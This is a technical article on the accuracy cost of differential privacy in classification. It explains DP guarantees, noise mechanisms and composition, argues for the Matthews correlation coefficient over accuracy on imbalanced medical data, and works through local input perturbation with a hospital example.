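# The accuracy cost of protecting training data with differential privacy in classification

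## What differential privacy promises and where noise can be added

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical guarantee that the output of a computation on confidential records is almost equally likely whether or not any one record was included. Only a randomized computation can have this property, and the randomness is usually added noise. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006 and restated it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017). Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have since used DP. NIST, the US standards institute, regards it as a relatively mature technology that still lacks standards.

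Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patient records, each containing some measurements and a label that gives the diagnosis. Other clinics want a good classifier, a program that predicts the label from the measurements, but the hospital must not show them the records. It fits the classifier to some of the records (the training set) and checks its predictions on others (the test set). Publishing the fitted classifier can reveal whether a patient was in the training set, even if no records are published with it. In *Machine Learning with Differential Privacy*, Sarwate explains that removing one patient from the training set changes the coefficients in logistic regression, a standard method that gives each measurement a coefficient. An attacker who has all the other records could fit the classifier with and without that patient and see which version the hospital published. Adding noise to the coefficients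 makes the two versions harder to tell apart, but it also makes the classifier less accurate. Sarwate notes that a differentially private method needs more records to perform as well as an ordinary one.

Releasing only totals does not avoid the problem. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2013) gives the example of two innocent-looking questions to a medical database: how many people have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. The difference between the two exact answers reveals whether X has the trait.

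### The definition

Two datasets D and D′ are neighbours if one is a copy of the other with a single record added or removed. A randomised computation A, which the literature calls a mechanism, satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The probabilities come only from the random choices inside the mechanism A, so the guarantee requires no assumptions about how the data arose or what an attacker already knows. The guarantee is a property of A and does not depend on how sensitive a particular dataset looks.

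The privacy budget, ε, limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. The limit is a factor of 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. At ε = 0 the output is perfectly private but useless, because it does not depend on the data.

The number δ is a small allowance for outputs on which the ε bound may fail. The guarantee is called pure DP when δ = 0 and approximate DP otherwise. If δ is too large, the guarantee can be meaningless. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (Karmitsa, Airola and colleagues, 2025) notes that a mechanism can pick one of n people at random, publish that person's data without any noise, and still satisfy the definition if δ exceeds 1/n. The usual advice is therefore to set δ far below 1/n, which for the hospital means far below 0.0001. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) explains that the common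 mechanisms do not fail this badly in practice, because a somewhat looser bound still holds when their ε bound fails.

Comparing published values of ε depends on how each paper defines neighbouring datasets. Some work defines neighbours by replacing a record instead of adding or removing one. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so the same ε gives a guarantee about twice as strong under the replacement definition.

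### What ε means to an attacker

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain patient's record was in the training set, and starts with some degree of suspicion. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition, and pure DP caps that ratio at e^ε. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) derives the resulting ceiling for any starting belief. For an attacker who starts at 50:50 it is 1/(1 + e^−ε), which gives about 73% at ε = 1 and 99.97% at ε = 8. The same formula yields the other entries here:

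| ε | Ceiling from a 1% suspicion | Ceiling from 10% | Ceiling from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10.9% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 5 | 60% | 94% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

These upper limits on belief assume a very well-informed attacker. The blogger Ted, in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, derives them for someone who knows the entire database except the target, and they also hold for anyone who knows less. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) adds that pure DP is exactly equivalent to such limits only if the attacker also knows the target's attributes. Few real attackers know this much, so although the guarantee no longer rules out near-certainty when ε is large, this doesn't show that anyone can reach it.

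The change in the attacker's belief is more informative about a release than the final belief. An attacker who was 95% sure beforehand and is 96% sure afterwards has learned little from the hospital. *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) makes this argument for data holders who must decide whether to publish. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) similarly proposes explaining the budget to participants as the factor by which taking part multiplies the odds that someone compromises their record.

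The guarantee also limits how accurately an attacker can tell who was in the training set (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025, *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*). Under pure DP with ε = 1, an attacker who mistakes 5% of the people outside the training set for members can correctly identify at most 13.6% of those inside it. At ε = 8, that limit is 99.97%.

Ponomareva and colleagues report that practitioners usually choose ε below 1 for simple statistics and up to 10 for deep learning. At the upper end, the formal bound hardly constrains a strong attacker, but the researchers still see advantages in training with a weak guarantee over training with none.

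### Sensitivity and the two standard kinds of noise

The amount of noise a release needs depends on how much one record can change it. The sensitivity of a quantity is the largest change that adding or removing one record can cause in any possible dataset. A count has sensitivity 1, and a sum of ages has a sensitivity equal to the highest possible age. A sum of incomes has no finite sensitivity, because there is no upper limit on what one person could earn. The gradients used to train a neural network have no finite sensitivity either. Clipping solves this by scaling down or cutting off any contribution above a fixed limit, which then becomes the sensitivity. Lowering the limit reduces the noise needed but distorts large contributions more.

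The Laplace mechanism adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. Its density at y is proportional to e^(−|y|/b), where the scale b is the sensitivity divided by ε. Shifting the true value by the full sensitivity then changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^ε, as pure DP requires. Karmitsa and colleagues check this on a hospital count at ε = 1. If three patients have a disease, the density of the published value 4 is ½e^−1, or 0.18. If one of them drops out, the true count is 2 and the density at 4 is ½e^−2, or 0.07. The ratio of the two densities is e, the maximum allowed at ε = 1.

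The standard deviation of this noise is √2 times the scale, so a count released at ε = 1 has an error of about 1.4, and 95% of releases fall within 3 of the truth. That error is trivial for a count of 1,000, where the published figure will nearly always lie between 997 and 1,003. For a count of 5, the range is 2 to 8, so a reader cannot tell whether the condition is rare or three times as common. The noise is the same in both cases because it depends on the sensitivity and ε, not on the size of the count. NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* list the larger effect of noise on small groups as a hazard, since it can create or amplify bias.

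The Gaussian mechanism draws its noise from the normal distribution instead. Its standard deviation is

σ = sensitivity × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

and it gives approximate DP only, never pure DP. This classical formula comes with a proof only for ε below 1. Larger budgets need refined versions. For a single count the Gaussian mechanism is the worse choice: at ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ its standard deviation is 9.7, against 2.8 for Laplace noise. The picture reverses when the output has many components, because the two mechanisms measure sensitivity differently. Laplace noise depends on the sum of the absolute changes in all components, Gaussian noise on the straight-line length of the change. If one record can shift each of 10,000 numbers by 1, the first measure is 10,000 and the second is 100. With the same ε and δ, each number then needs Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 28,000 or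 Gaussian noise of about 970. Neural networks have at least that many parameters, which is why private training nearly always uses Gaussian noise.

### How guarantees add up and carry over

Budgets add. If a holder runs several mechanisms on the same records, the combined release has the sum of their ε values and the sum of their δ values. An analyst with a total budget of 0.5 can publish five statistics at 0.1 each. The rule, known as composition, applies across institutions too. Dwork and colleagues consider two hospitals with overlapping patients, each publishing at ε without regard to the other: a patient of both has a guarantee of 2ε. (Mechanisms that work on separate, non-overlapping groups of people do not add up in this way, and the largest single ε applies.)

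For long computations, the plain sum overstates the privacy loss. The advanced composition theorem, which Karmitsa and colleagues state in full, bounds the total for k steps of ε each by √(2k ln(1/δ′))·ε + kε(e^ε − 1), with an extra allowance δ′. For 100 steps at ε = 0.1, the plain sum is 10, while the theorem gives about 5.9 with δ′ = 10⁻⁵. Newer accounting methods give still tighter bounds. Model training consists of thousands of such steps, so a good part of the progress in private training has come from better accounting, without any change to the noise.

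Sarwate also warns that filling in missing values, rescaling the measurements and choosing a model's settings by trial runs all use the private records and therefore consume privacy budget. Most research studies one component at a time, but a whole pipeline can have a higher ε than its training step.

Under a second property, called post-processing, anything computed from a DP output without going back to the raw records keeps the same guarantee. An attacker cannot weaken that guarantee by analyzing the output, however much computing power or outside data they have. Noise added at one step also protects whatever is computed from that step's output. If the gradients satisfy DP, for example, so do the model trained with them and its predictions.

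### Who sees the raw records

In central DP, a trusted holder, such as the hospital, keeps the raw records and adds noise only to what it releases. The guarantee covers only the release, so it doesn't protect the stored records if someone breaks into the server. In local DP, each person or device adds noise before sending anything, so nobody else sees a raw record. Local DP also has a stricter definition, which requires that any two possible values of a record, however different, lead to almost the same distribution of outputs.

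Local DP's stricter protection makes results less accurate. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question by randomised response, in which each person flips a coin to decide whether to answer truthfully or at random. This gives each person local DP with ε of about 1.1, and the estimated number of "yes" answers has a standard deviation of up to 27. A trusted data holder could publish the same total at the same ε with a standard deviation of 1.3. Dwork and colleagues show that this gap grows with the square root of the number of people. Intermediate arrangements use cryptography so that the server sees only the total and each participant needs to add only a little noise.

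### One record or a whole collection

The guarantee covers a single record. By group privacy, a group of k records is protected only at kε, and under approximate DP δ grows even faster, to k·e^(kε)·δ. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example in which each person contributes up to 20 training examples and training satisfies DP with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻²⁴ for each example. The guarantee for a whole person is then ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, which is too weak to be useful. The data holder can cap the number of examples per person, or define a record as everything one person contributed and add enough noise to protect all of it. A reported ε therefore means little unless the reader knows what counts as a record.

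The guarantee doesn't meaningfully protect the hospital's collection as a whole, because ε = 1 for each record becomes ε = 10,000 for all 10,000 records. No mechanism could fix this and still produce a useful classifier, which has to reveal what the records have in common. Dwork and colleagues observe that if ε were far smaller than one divided by the number of records, even two completely different datasets would produce nearly the same output, and nobody could learn anything from it.

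Some of what a differentially private analysis reveals will affect individuals. In Dwork and Roth's standard example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer then raises a smoker's premiums. The smoker may be worse off, but would have been just as badly off without taking part, so DP does not count this as a breach. Patients can reasonably accept that reasoning. DP offers much less protection to a data owner whose secret is the overall pattern, such as a company that has spent years measuring which compounds work.

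### Where the noise can enter

Because of post-processing, the holder can choose the point at which to add noise. Ponomareva and colleagues give a rule of thumb: the further from the raw data the noise enters, the less performance it costs, and the less the holder can safely release. Noise on the records themselves is the hardest case, since the result has to withstand every possible use. Noise on predictions is the easiest, provided the holder answers only a limited number of queries. When the number of queries is large, noise during training often gives the better trade-off. The possible points are:

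- the records, which the owner perturbs one by one before sharing them;
- the gradients, the corrections computed from each record during training, which DP-SGD clips and adds noise to at every step;
- the finished model, whose coefficients receive noise once, after ordinary training;
- teacher votes, where models trained on separate parts of the private data vote on the labels of other data, and a student model learns only from the noisy result;
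- synthetic data, artificial records drawn from a noisy statistical description of the real ones.

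## Measuring the loss with accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient

The accuracy penalty is the drop in a classifier's test performance, on a stated metric, relative to the same task without noise. This definition applies wherever the noise is added. The size of the penalty can depend heavily on the metric. Suppose the hospital trains one version of its classifier without noise and another with DP, then tests both on the same 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

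### The confusion matrix and the simpler metrics

A confusion matrix counts the four possible outcomes of a prediction. With sick patients as the positive class, true positives (TP) are sick patients the classifier labels sick, and false negatives (FN) are sick patients it labels healthy. False positives (FP) are healthy patients it labels sick, and true negatives (TN) are healthy patients it labels healthy.

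| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 80 | 20 | 30 | 870 | 95.0% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| With noise | 30 | 70 | 20 | 880 | 91.0% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Every patient labelled healthy | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 90.0% | 0 | undefined, by convention 0 |

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, falls by only 4 points, even though the classifier now misses 70 of the 100 sick patients. The drop is small because most patients are healthy. A program that labels everyone healthy is right 90% of the time (last row), only 5 points less than the noise-free classifier, and the noise removes 4 of those 5 points. The problem gets worse as the disease gets rarer. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives the example of a test set with 1% positives, where labeling everyone healthy is 99% accurate.

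The F1 score equals 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN). It combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with sensitivity (also called recall), the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. The formula omits true negatives, and the score changes if the healthy patients become the positive class.

Most classifiers score each case and label it positive if the score exceeds a threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) evaluates the scores without a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

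### The Matthews correlation coefficient

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)).

For the noise-free classifier, the numerator is 80 × 870 − 30 × 20 = 69,000. The denominator is the square root of 110 × 100 × 900 × 890, or about 93,900, so the MCC is 0.74. With noise, the numerator is 25,000 and the denominator is about 65,400, so the MCC is 0.38. The noise lowers accuracy by 4 points and roughly halves the MCC.

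The Matthews correlation coefficient is the Pearson correlation between the true classes and the predicted classes, both coded as zeros and ones. It ranges from −1, when every prediction is wrong, to 1, when every prediction is right. Predicting by coin toss gives an expected value of 0.

If a classifier never predicts the positive class, TP + FP is zero and the MCC formula becomes 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replace the zeros in the confusion matrix with a tiny number and find that MCC tends to 0 as that number shrinks, which justifies the usual convention of setting MCC to 0. This matters for private training because strong noise can produce such classifiers. Faustini, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Calibration and Metric Differential Privacy in Language Models*, cite earlier experiments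 in which a low ε biased a sentiment classifier towards a single class. Leaving out runs with an undefined MCC would make the private method look better than it is.

For several classes, Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives a compact form. Let pᵢ be the share of cases that belong to class i and bᵢ the share that the classifier assigns to it. Then

MCC = (accuracy − chance) / √((1 − Σbᵢ²)(1 − Σpᵢ²)), where chance = Σpᵢbᵢ.

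Chance is the accuracy expected from assigning the same mix of labels at random. With two classes, the result agrees with the first formula. The hospital's noise-free classifier labels 11% of patients sick when 10% are, so chance is 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.89 = 81.2%, and its accuracy of 95% is 13.8 points above that. For the noisy classifier, chance is 86%, and its accuracy is 5 points above that.

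### The case for MCC

Matthews devised the coefficient in 1975 to score predictions of protein structure, and it later became a common metric in bioinformatics. *A Comparison of MCC and CEN Error Measures in Multi-Class Prediction* (Jurman, Riccadonna and Furlanello, 2012) reports that a project led by the US Food and Drug Administration used it to compare about 13,000 models.

Chicco and Jurman are the best-known advocates of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). In one of their examples, a test set has 91 sick patients and 9 healthy ones, and a classifier correctly labels 90 of the sick patients but labels all the healthy ones sick too. Despite this failure, accuracy is 0.90 and F1 is 0.95, whereas MCC is −0.03. If the healthy class is treated as the positive one instead, F1 drops to 0 and MCC stays the same.

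Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) later made the argument in general terms in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. They consider four rates: sensitivity, specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly labelled), precision, and the share of negative predictions that are correct. A high MCC guarantees that all four are high, while a high accuracy or F1 score guarantees only two.

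The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is useful in privacy research, where medical datasets often have one rare class. *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) uses MCC for its classification tasks because it draws on the whole confusion matrix and has a fixed value for random predictions. Faustini and colleagues used accuracy for two sets of film reviews but MCC for a dataset with an imbalanced test set.

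### Objections

MCC depends on how common the positive class is, even when the classifier treats sick and healthy patients exactly as before. Chicco and colleagues show this by rewriting the formula:

MCC = √(p(1 − p) / (b(1 − b))) × (sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where p is the share of actual positives and b the share of positive predictions. Applying it to the hospital's two classifiers, with their sensitivity and specificity held fixed, gives these values for other populations:

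| Share of sick patients | Accuracy, without → with noise | MCC, without → with noise | Fall in MCC | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88.3% → 63.9% | 0.778 → 0.378 | 0.400 | 51% |
| 10% | 95.0% → 91.0% | 0.735 → 0.382 | 0.353 | 48% |
| 1% | 96.5% → 97.1% | 0.385 → 0.177 | 0.208 | 54% |

The noise-free classifier has an MCC of 0.38 where 1% of patients are sick, about the same as the noisy classifier where 10% are. An MCC of 0.38 in one paper and 0.74 in another is therefore no evidence that the second method is better. Chicco and colleagues accept this and advise against comparing MCC values from different datasets. This is much less of a problem when measuring the loss from adding noise, because both classifiers are tested on the same data. In this example, the relative fall in MCC also varies less than the absolute fall. Accuracy is a far worse measure of the loss. Where the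 disease is rarest, accuracy rises with noise because the noisy classifier raises fewer false alarms.

Researchers who must compare datasets can use balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which does not change with class frequency. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for that reason. It can hide a flood of false alarms, though. Chicco and colleagues describe a classifier with 99% sensitivity and 95% specificity on 100,001 people, 101 of them sick. Balanced accuracy is 0.97, yet the classifier produces 5,000 false alarms for 100 correct detections, and MCC is only 0.14. (That low value does not mean the classifier is guessing. A positive result makes illness 19 times as likely as before.)

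MCC also depends on the decision threshold. Noise can shift a classifier's scores so that the old threshold no longer suits them, and a new threshold might then recover part of the measured loss. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) found that the best threshold for several metrics, including MCC, also shifted greatly with class frequency in simulations where positives ranged from one in a hundred to one in a million. A comparison can account for these effects by choosing the threshold by the same rule for both classifiers, on data outside the test set, and reporting AUC as well. If MCC falls sharply and AUC hardly moves, the threshold is probably the cause, but if both fall, the noise has damaged the ranking of patients.

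Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, propose making MCC the standard metric in place of AUC. It seems better to keep both when measuring how much noise reduces performance. AUC alone would not be enough because it does not show the burden of false alarms in practice, as *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) points out.

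Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, objects to the square-root factor in the formula above because it grows as a classifier's predictions favor one class more heavily, whether or not that makes the classifier more useful. On a test set with 500 cases in each class, a classifier that makes 125 errors on each class has an MCC of 0.50, while one that makes all 250 errors on a single class has an MCC of 0.58.

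In the hospital example, the noisy classifier labels 50 patients sick instead of 110, so the factor rises from 0.96 to 1.38. As a result, MCC falls by only 48%, while sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 falls by 64%. A hospital that mainly wants to find sick patients would underestimate its loss if it looked only at MCC. MCC's smaller fall is partly justified, though, because MCC also reflects how far one can trust a positive prediction, and precision fell less, from 73% to 60%.

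Finally, *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025) notes that the formula ignores the consequences of each error. Ferrer prefers expected cost, which gives each type of error an explicit weight. If missing a sick patient is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted errors total 230 for the noise-free classifier and 720 for the noisy one. The noise more than triples the harm and leaves the classifier only slightly better than labelling everyone sick, which would total 900. However, someone has to choose the weights, and researchers working with a public dataset often have no particular clinic in mind.

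Opitz argues that no metric can be perfect, because any single number leaves out part of the confusion matrix, and recommends reporting more than one. Publishing the matrix's four counts is even better, since readers can then calculate whichever metric they need. MCC is a sensible main metric for imbalanced data, as long as the counts are reported with it.

### What a fair comparison needs

The accuracy penalty is the difference in test accuracy between a private and a non-private classifier. Both need the same type of model, training records and test records, but not the same training settings. Faustini and colleagues cite findings that DP-SGD can work well with very different settings from ordinary training, so copying the ordinary settings can exaggerate the penalty. A carelessly tuned non-private baseline makes the penalty look too small.

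Training also needs to be repeated with several random seeds, which fix the starting weights, the order of the records and the noise. Ziller and colleagues ran each configuration five times. On a set of skin images, the standard deviation of MCC across runs was 0.014 without noise and 0.041 at ε = 1. At an ε of one billion, where the noise was negligible, the average MCC was 0.003 higher than without noise. That difference is well within the spread across runs, and a single pair of runs could easily have shown an apparent gain or loss of several hundredths.

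Running more random seeds does not make up for a small test set. With 100 sick patients, a measured sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The private and non-private classifiers label the same patients, so a paired test such as McNemar's, which is based on the cases where only one classifier is right, makes better use of the data than comparing two separate margins of error.

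Studies should report the loss in both absolute and relative terms. A fall of 0.35 in MCC leaves a weak classifier if the baseline was 0.74, and an almost useless one if it was 0.40. Relative losses make more sense for MCC than for accuracy, because an MCC of 0 means the predictions don't correlate with the true labels. The hospital's accuracy fell by 4% in relative terms, but a fall of much more than 5% would have put it below the program that labels everyone healthy.

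These figures mean little without the privacy guarantee that the noise provided. A paper should state ε, δ and the protected unit, meaning what counts as one record. It should also name the DP variant and the accounting method, since Faustini and colleagues warn that ε values are generally not comparable across variants.

Tuning on private data uses part of the privacy budget. If the hospital trains 20 versions on its patients' records at ε = 1 each and publishes the best, simple addition gives a total of ε = 20, although training the published version used only 1. The hospital can instead tune on public data, or divide its budget among the trial runs and accept more noise in each. Researchers who use public benchmark datasets can tune freely. If they report only the ε of the final run, their accuracy loss is smaller than a hospital's would be under the same total budget. Publishing the score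 of the noise-free baseline also releases information that the hospital's budget doesn't cover, because the baseline has no privacy guarantee.

Test results can also reveal information about the patients in the test set. Cormode and Markov (2022), in *Federated Calibration and Evaluation of Binary Classifiers*, point out that anyone who sees a prediction and learns whether it was correct can work out the true label. They calculate accuracy, precision, sensitivity and AUC under DP, with errors that shrink as the number of participants grows. Each of the hospital's patients affects only one of the four confusion-matrix counts, so the hospital can release all four at ε = 1 with an error of about 1.4 in each, the same as if it released only one. An error of that size in the noisy classifier's true positives would change its MCC by about 0.01.

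## Adding noise to the records before they are shared

The hospital can add noise at the earliest point by perturbing each patient's record separately and sharing only the perturbed copies. This method, called input perturbation, satisfies local DP. Because of DP's post-processing property, the recipients can train any classifier on the copies, as often as they like, without using more of the privacy budget.

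Apple, Google and Microsoft already collect usage statistics under local differential privacy. Classification is harder, and *Classification Under Local Differential Privacy with Model Reversal and Model Averaging* (Qin and Bai, 2026) gives two reasons: the noise disturbs the relationships among the features (the measurements in a record) and between features and labels, and each additional feature leaves less of the privacy budget for the others.

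### Preparing and releasing the records

Suppose each of the hospital's 10,000 records has 20 features. The hospital first clips each feature to a lower and an upper limit and rescales it to run from 0 to 1. The limits should come from medical knowledge, because the smallest and largest values in the data would themselves reveal something about individual patients. Next, the hospital divides the budget. All 20 features describe the same patient, so their ε values add up, and a total of ε = 1 leaves 0.05 for each. (The label needs a share too, which these figures ignore.)

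Each feature has a range of 1, so the Laplace noise has a scale of 1/0.05 = 20 and a standard deviation of 28. A blood pressure of 0.6 might become 31 or −17. The hospital releases these values, and the recipients train on them as usual.

Recipients can move impossible values back to the nearest limit without weakening privacy, but this doesn't restore the lost information. More than 97% of the values fall outside the range and become exactly 0 or 1. A patient with the highest possible blood pressure then has a 50% chance of appearing as a 1, compared with 48% for a patient with the lowest. To reduce the standard deviation of the noise to 0.28 on a single record, the hospital would need ε = 5 per feature, or 100 in total, a level at which the formal guarantee is meaningless.

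### The gap between local and central noise

Some of the noise cancels out when a recipient averages many records. The average of one feature over 10,000 records has a noise standard deviation of 28/√10,000, or 0.28, which is still more than a quarter of the range. A trusted hospital could compute the average itself and add noise once. One patient can change that average by at most 1/10,000, so with the same ε of 0.05 the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.003.

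The ratio of 100 between these two errors is the square root of the number of records. If a feature has range R, local noise has a standard deviation of √2·R/ε on each record, and averaging n records reduces it to √2·R/(ε√n). The central average has sensitivity R/n, so its noise has a standard deviation of √2·R/(εn), which is smaller by a factor of √n. Because the central error shrinks faster as the dataset grows, matching the error of a trusted holder with 10,000 records would take 10,000², or 100 million, records with local noise.

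A trusted hospital gets this advantage only if it releases something that combines many patients' data, such as averages or a classifier. If it releases the rows themselves, each row needs the full noise because it depends on only one patient.

A classifier has to learn how sick patients differ from healthy ones. Suppose 1,000 of the patients are sick, and their average on some feature is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the healthy patients. Even with exact labels, the noise in the measured difference has a standard deviation of 0.94, nearly five times the true difference. A recipient would correctly identify which group has the higher average only 58% of the time. Reducing the error to 0.05 would take about 3.6 million records.

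The noise distorts relationships between features even more, because the noise in one feature multiplies the noise in the other. With 10,000 records, the measured covariance of two features has an error of about 8, while the true covariance of two quantities between 0 and 1 is never above 0.25. Reducing the error to a tenth of that maximum would take about a billion records.

Estimated averages are less noisy if each patient reports only one randomly chosen feature and uses the whole privacy budget on it. Each feature then has about 500 reports, each with a noise standard deviation of 1.4, so the noise in its average has a standard deviation of 0.06 instead of 0.28. But no record contains two features, so a classifier cannot learn from combinations such as high blood pressure in a young patient.

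### Randomised response for labels

Randomised response is the standard choice for a yes-or-no diagnosis, where Laplace noise makes little sense. The version used here keeps the true label with probability q = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise. At ε = 1, q is 0.73, so about 27% of the labels flip.

Among the hospital's 10,000 patients, 1,000 are sick. After the noise is added, about 731 of them are still labeled sick, but so are about 2,420 of the 9,000 healthy patients. Only 23% of the 3,151 patients labeled sick actually are. A doctor who relied on the individual labels would be wrong about most of the supposed cases, which is the protection the patients want.

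A learning algorithm can cope better than the doctor, because everyone knows the flip rate. If a patient with certain features has a probability η of being sick, the probability that the noised label says "sick" is

η′ = ½ + (2q − 1)(η − ½).

At ε = 1 the factor 2q − 1 is 0.46. The noise moves every probability closer to ½ but doesn't change their order or move any of them across ½. With enough records, a classifier that labels patients sick when η′ exceeds ½ therefore makes the same decisions as one trained on true labels. Any other threshold has to be converted to the noised scale. For example, a hospital that wants to flag everyone with a risk above 20% should set the threshold at 36%.

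Flipping labels still increases the number of records needed. When half the patients are sick, estimating that share takes 4.7 times as many records with flipped labels as with true ones. When 10% are sick, it takes 11 times as many, because the flips add the same amount of noise to a much smaller signal. A large dataset can compensate for this, so local DP is far more practical when only the label is secret.

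If the features are secret too, the privacy budget must be split between them and the label. Giving the label half of a total ε of 1 raises its flip rate to 38%. Each of the 20 features then gets an ε of 0.025, so the noise added to it has a standard deviation of 57.

### Testing a classifier on flipped labels

Noised labels also distort the test results. Suppose the hospital's noise-free classifier, with 95% accuracy and an MCC of 0.74, runs on the true features of the 1,000 test patients, but the evaluator sees only labels randomly flipped at ε = 1. On average, the measured accuracy falls to 71% and the MCC to 0.22, even though the classifier's predictions are the same.

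MCC is a correlation, which makes the size of this effect easy to derive. The flips don't depend on the prediction, so they multiply the covariance between predictions and labels by 2q − 1. They also change the share of positive labels from p to p′ = (1 − q) + (2q − 1)p, and with it the variance of the labels. Together,

measured MCC = true MCC × (2q − 1) × √(p(1 − p) / (p′(1 − p′))).

| Share of truly sick patients | Share marked sick at ε = 1 | Factor on MCC |
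|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.46 |
| 10% | 32% | 0.30 |
| 1% | 27% | 0.10 |

The factor is also the highest MCC that any classifier can be expected to get when tested on noised labels. If 10% of patients are sick, even a perfect classifier would have a measured MCC of only 0.30. A paper that trains and tests on noised labels will therefore report a much larger loss of accuracy than patients would experience, and will exaggerate it most for rare diseases.

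An evaluator who knows ε can undo the bias by dividing by the factor, but this also magnifies random error. On 1,000 patients, the measured MCC of 0.22 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the corrected value of 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.11, which is too large to detect a moderate loss. Researchers with a public benchmark should test on the true labels. A hospital could keep a small set of true labels and publish only noised confusion-matrix counts.

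### Repairing classifiers trained on noised records

If the noise is strong enough, a classifier can learn a pattern backwards and do worse than guessing. Qin and Bai use a method they call model reversal, which swaps the two answers of any classifier that is usually wrong, so that it is usually right.

The server has to find out which classifiers are usually wrong without seeing clean data. Qin and Bai divide the participants into two groups. The first group sends noised features and labels, and the server trains many weak classifiers on random subsets of these records. Participants in the second group send no records. Instead, each runs one of the classifiers on their own true data and reports a single bit, right or wrong, through randomised response. That bit uses the participant's whole privacy budget, so it carries far more information than a record whose budget is split across 20 features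 and a label.

The server's unbiased estimate of a classifier's true accuracy is (r + q − 1)/(2q − 1), where r is the share of "right" answers it receives. With 500 respondents at ε = 1, the standard error of this estimate is at most about 5 percentage points. The server reverses the predictions of every classifier with an estimated accuracy below 50%. It then averages the classifiers, giving more weight to those with higher estimates and none to those below a chosen cutoff. Each participant can use the full ε on only one classifier, because checking k of them would leave ε/k for each answer.

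Qin and Bai report substantial accuracy gains on simulated and real data. They also suggest using more participants for checking than for training, since additional heavily noised records may add little. Their theory supports this advice. They derive an upper bound on how much worse a classifier trained on noised records is than the best possible one, and three of the bound's four terms do not shrink as the training set grows. Those three terms measure how far the noised data differ from the real data. The bound can be pessimistic because, when only the labels are noised, two of these terms stay above zero even though the best classifier is unchanged.

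Reversal is less suitable for rare diseases, because it relies on accuracy. For example, a classifier that flags 110 of 1,000 patients, but only 5 of the 100 who are sick, does worse than chance at finding sick patients and has an MCC of −0.06. Yet its accuracy is 80%, so the rule would not reverse it. Participants could instead report in a way that lets the server estimate the whole confusion matrix, though the estimates would be noisier. Qin and Bai suggest something similar for extending the method to more than two classes.

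### Noising the inputs of a finished classifier

Much of the recent experimental work starts with a good classifier already trained on public data, and users add noise to their own data before sending it in for a prediction. This avoids the difficulty of training on noised records, but each prediction has to rely on a single noised record, while training can average the noise over thousands. These experiments therefore show how much information survives in a noised record, not how much accuracy is lost by training on such records.

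Ha, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian-Guided Anisotropic Noise Reshaping for Enhancing Representation Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, ran such a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the public training images without noise. The network then summarised each of 10,000 test images as 64 numbers, and they added noise to those numbers before classification. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

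| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| Laplace noise | 10% | 11% | 13% |
| Laplace noise, reshaped | 11% | 17% | 27% |
| PrivUnit2 | 12% | 24% | 40% |
| PrivUnit2, reshaped | 14% | 41% | 65% |

With plain Laplace noise, accuracy is only 13% even at ε = 10, barely better than chance. The ten classes are equally common, so if the predictions are spread evenly too, this corresponds to an MCC of about 0.03, against 0.88 without noise. PrivUnit2 does better by treating the 64 numbers as a vector and sending only a randomised direction, which is more likely to point near the true direction than away from it.

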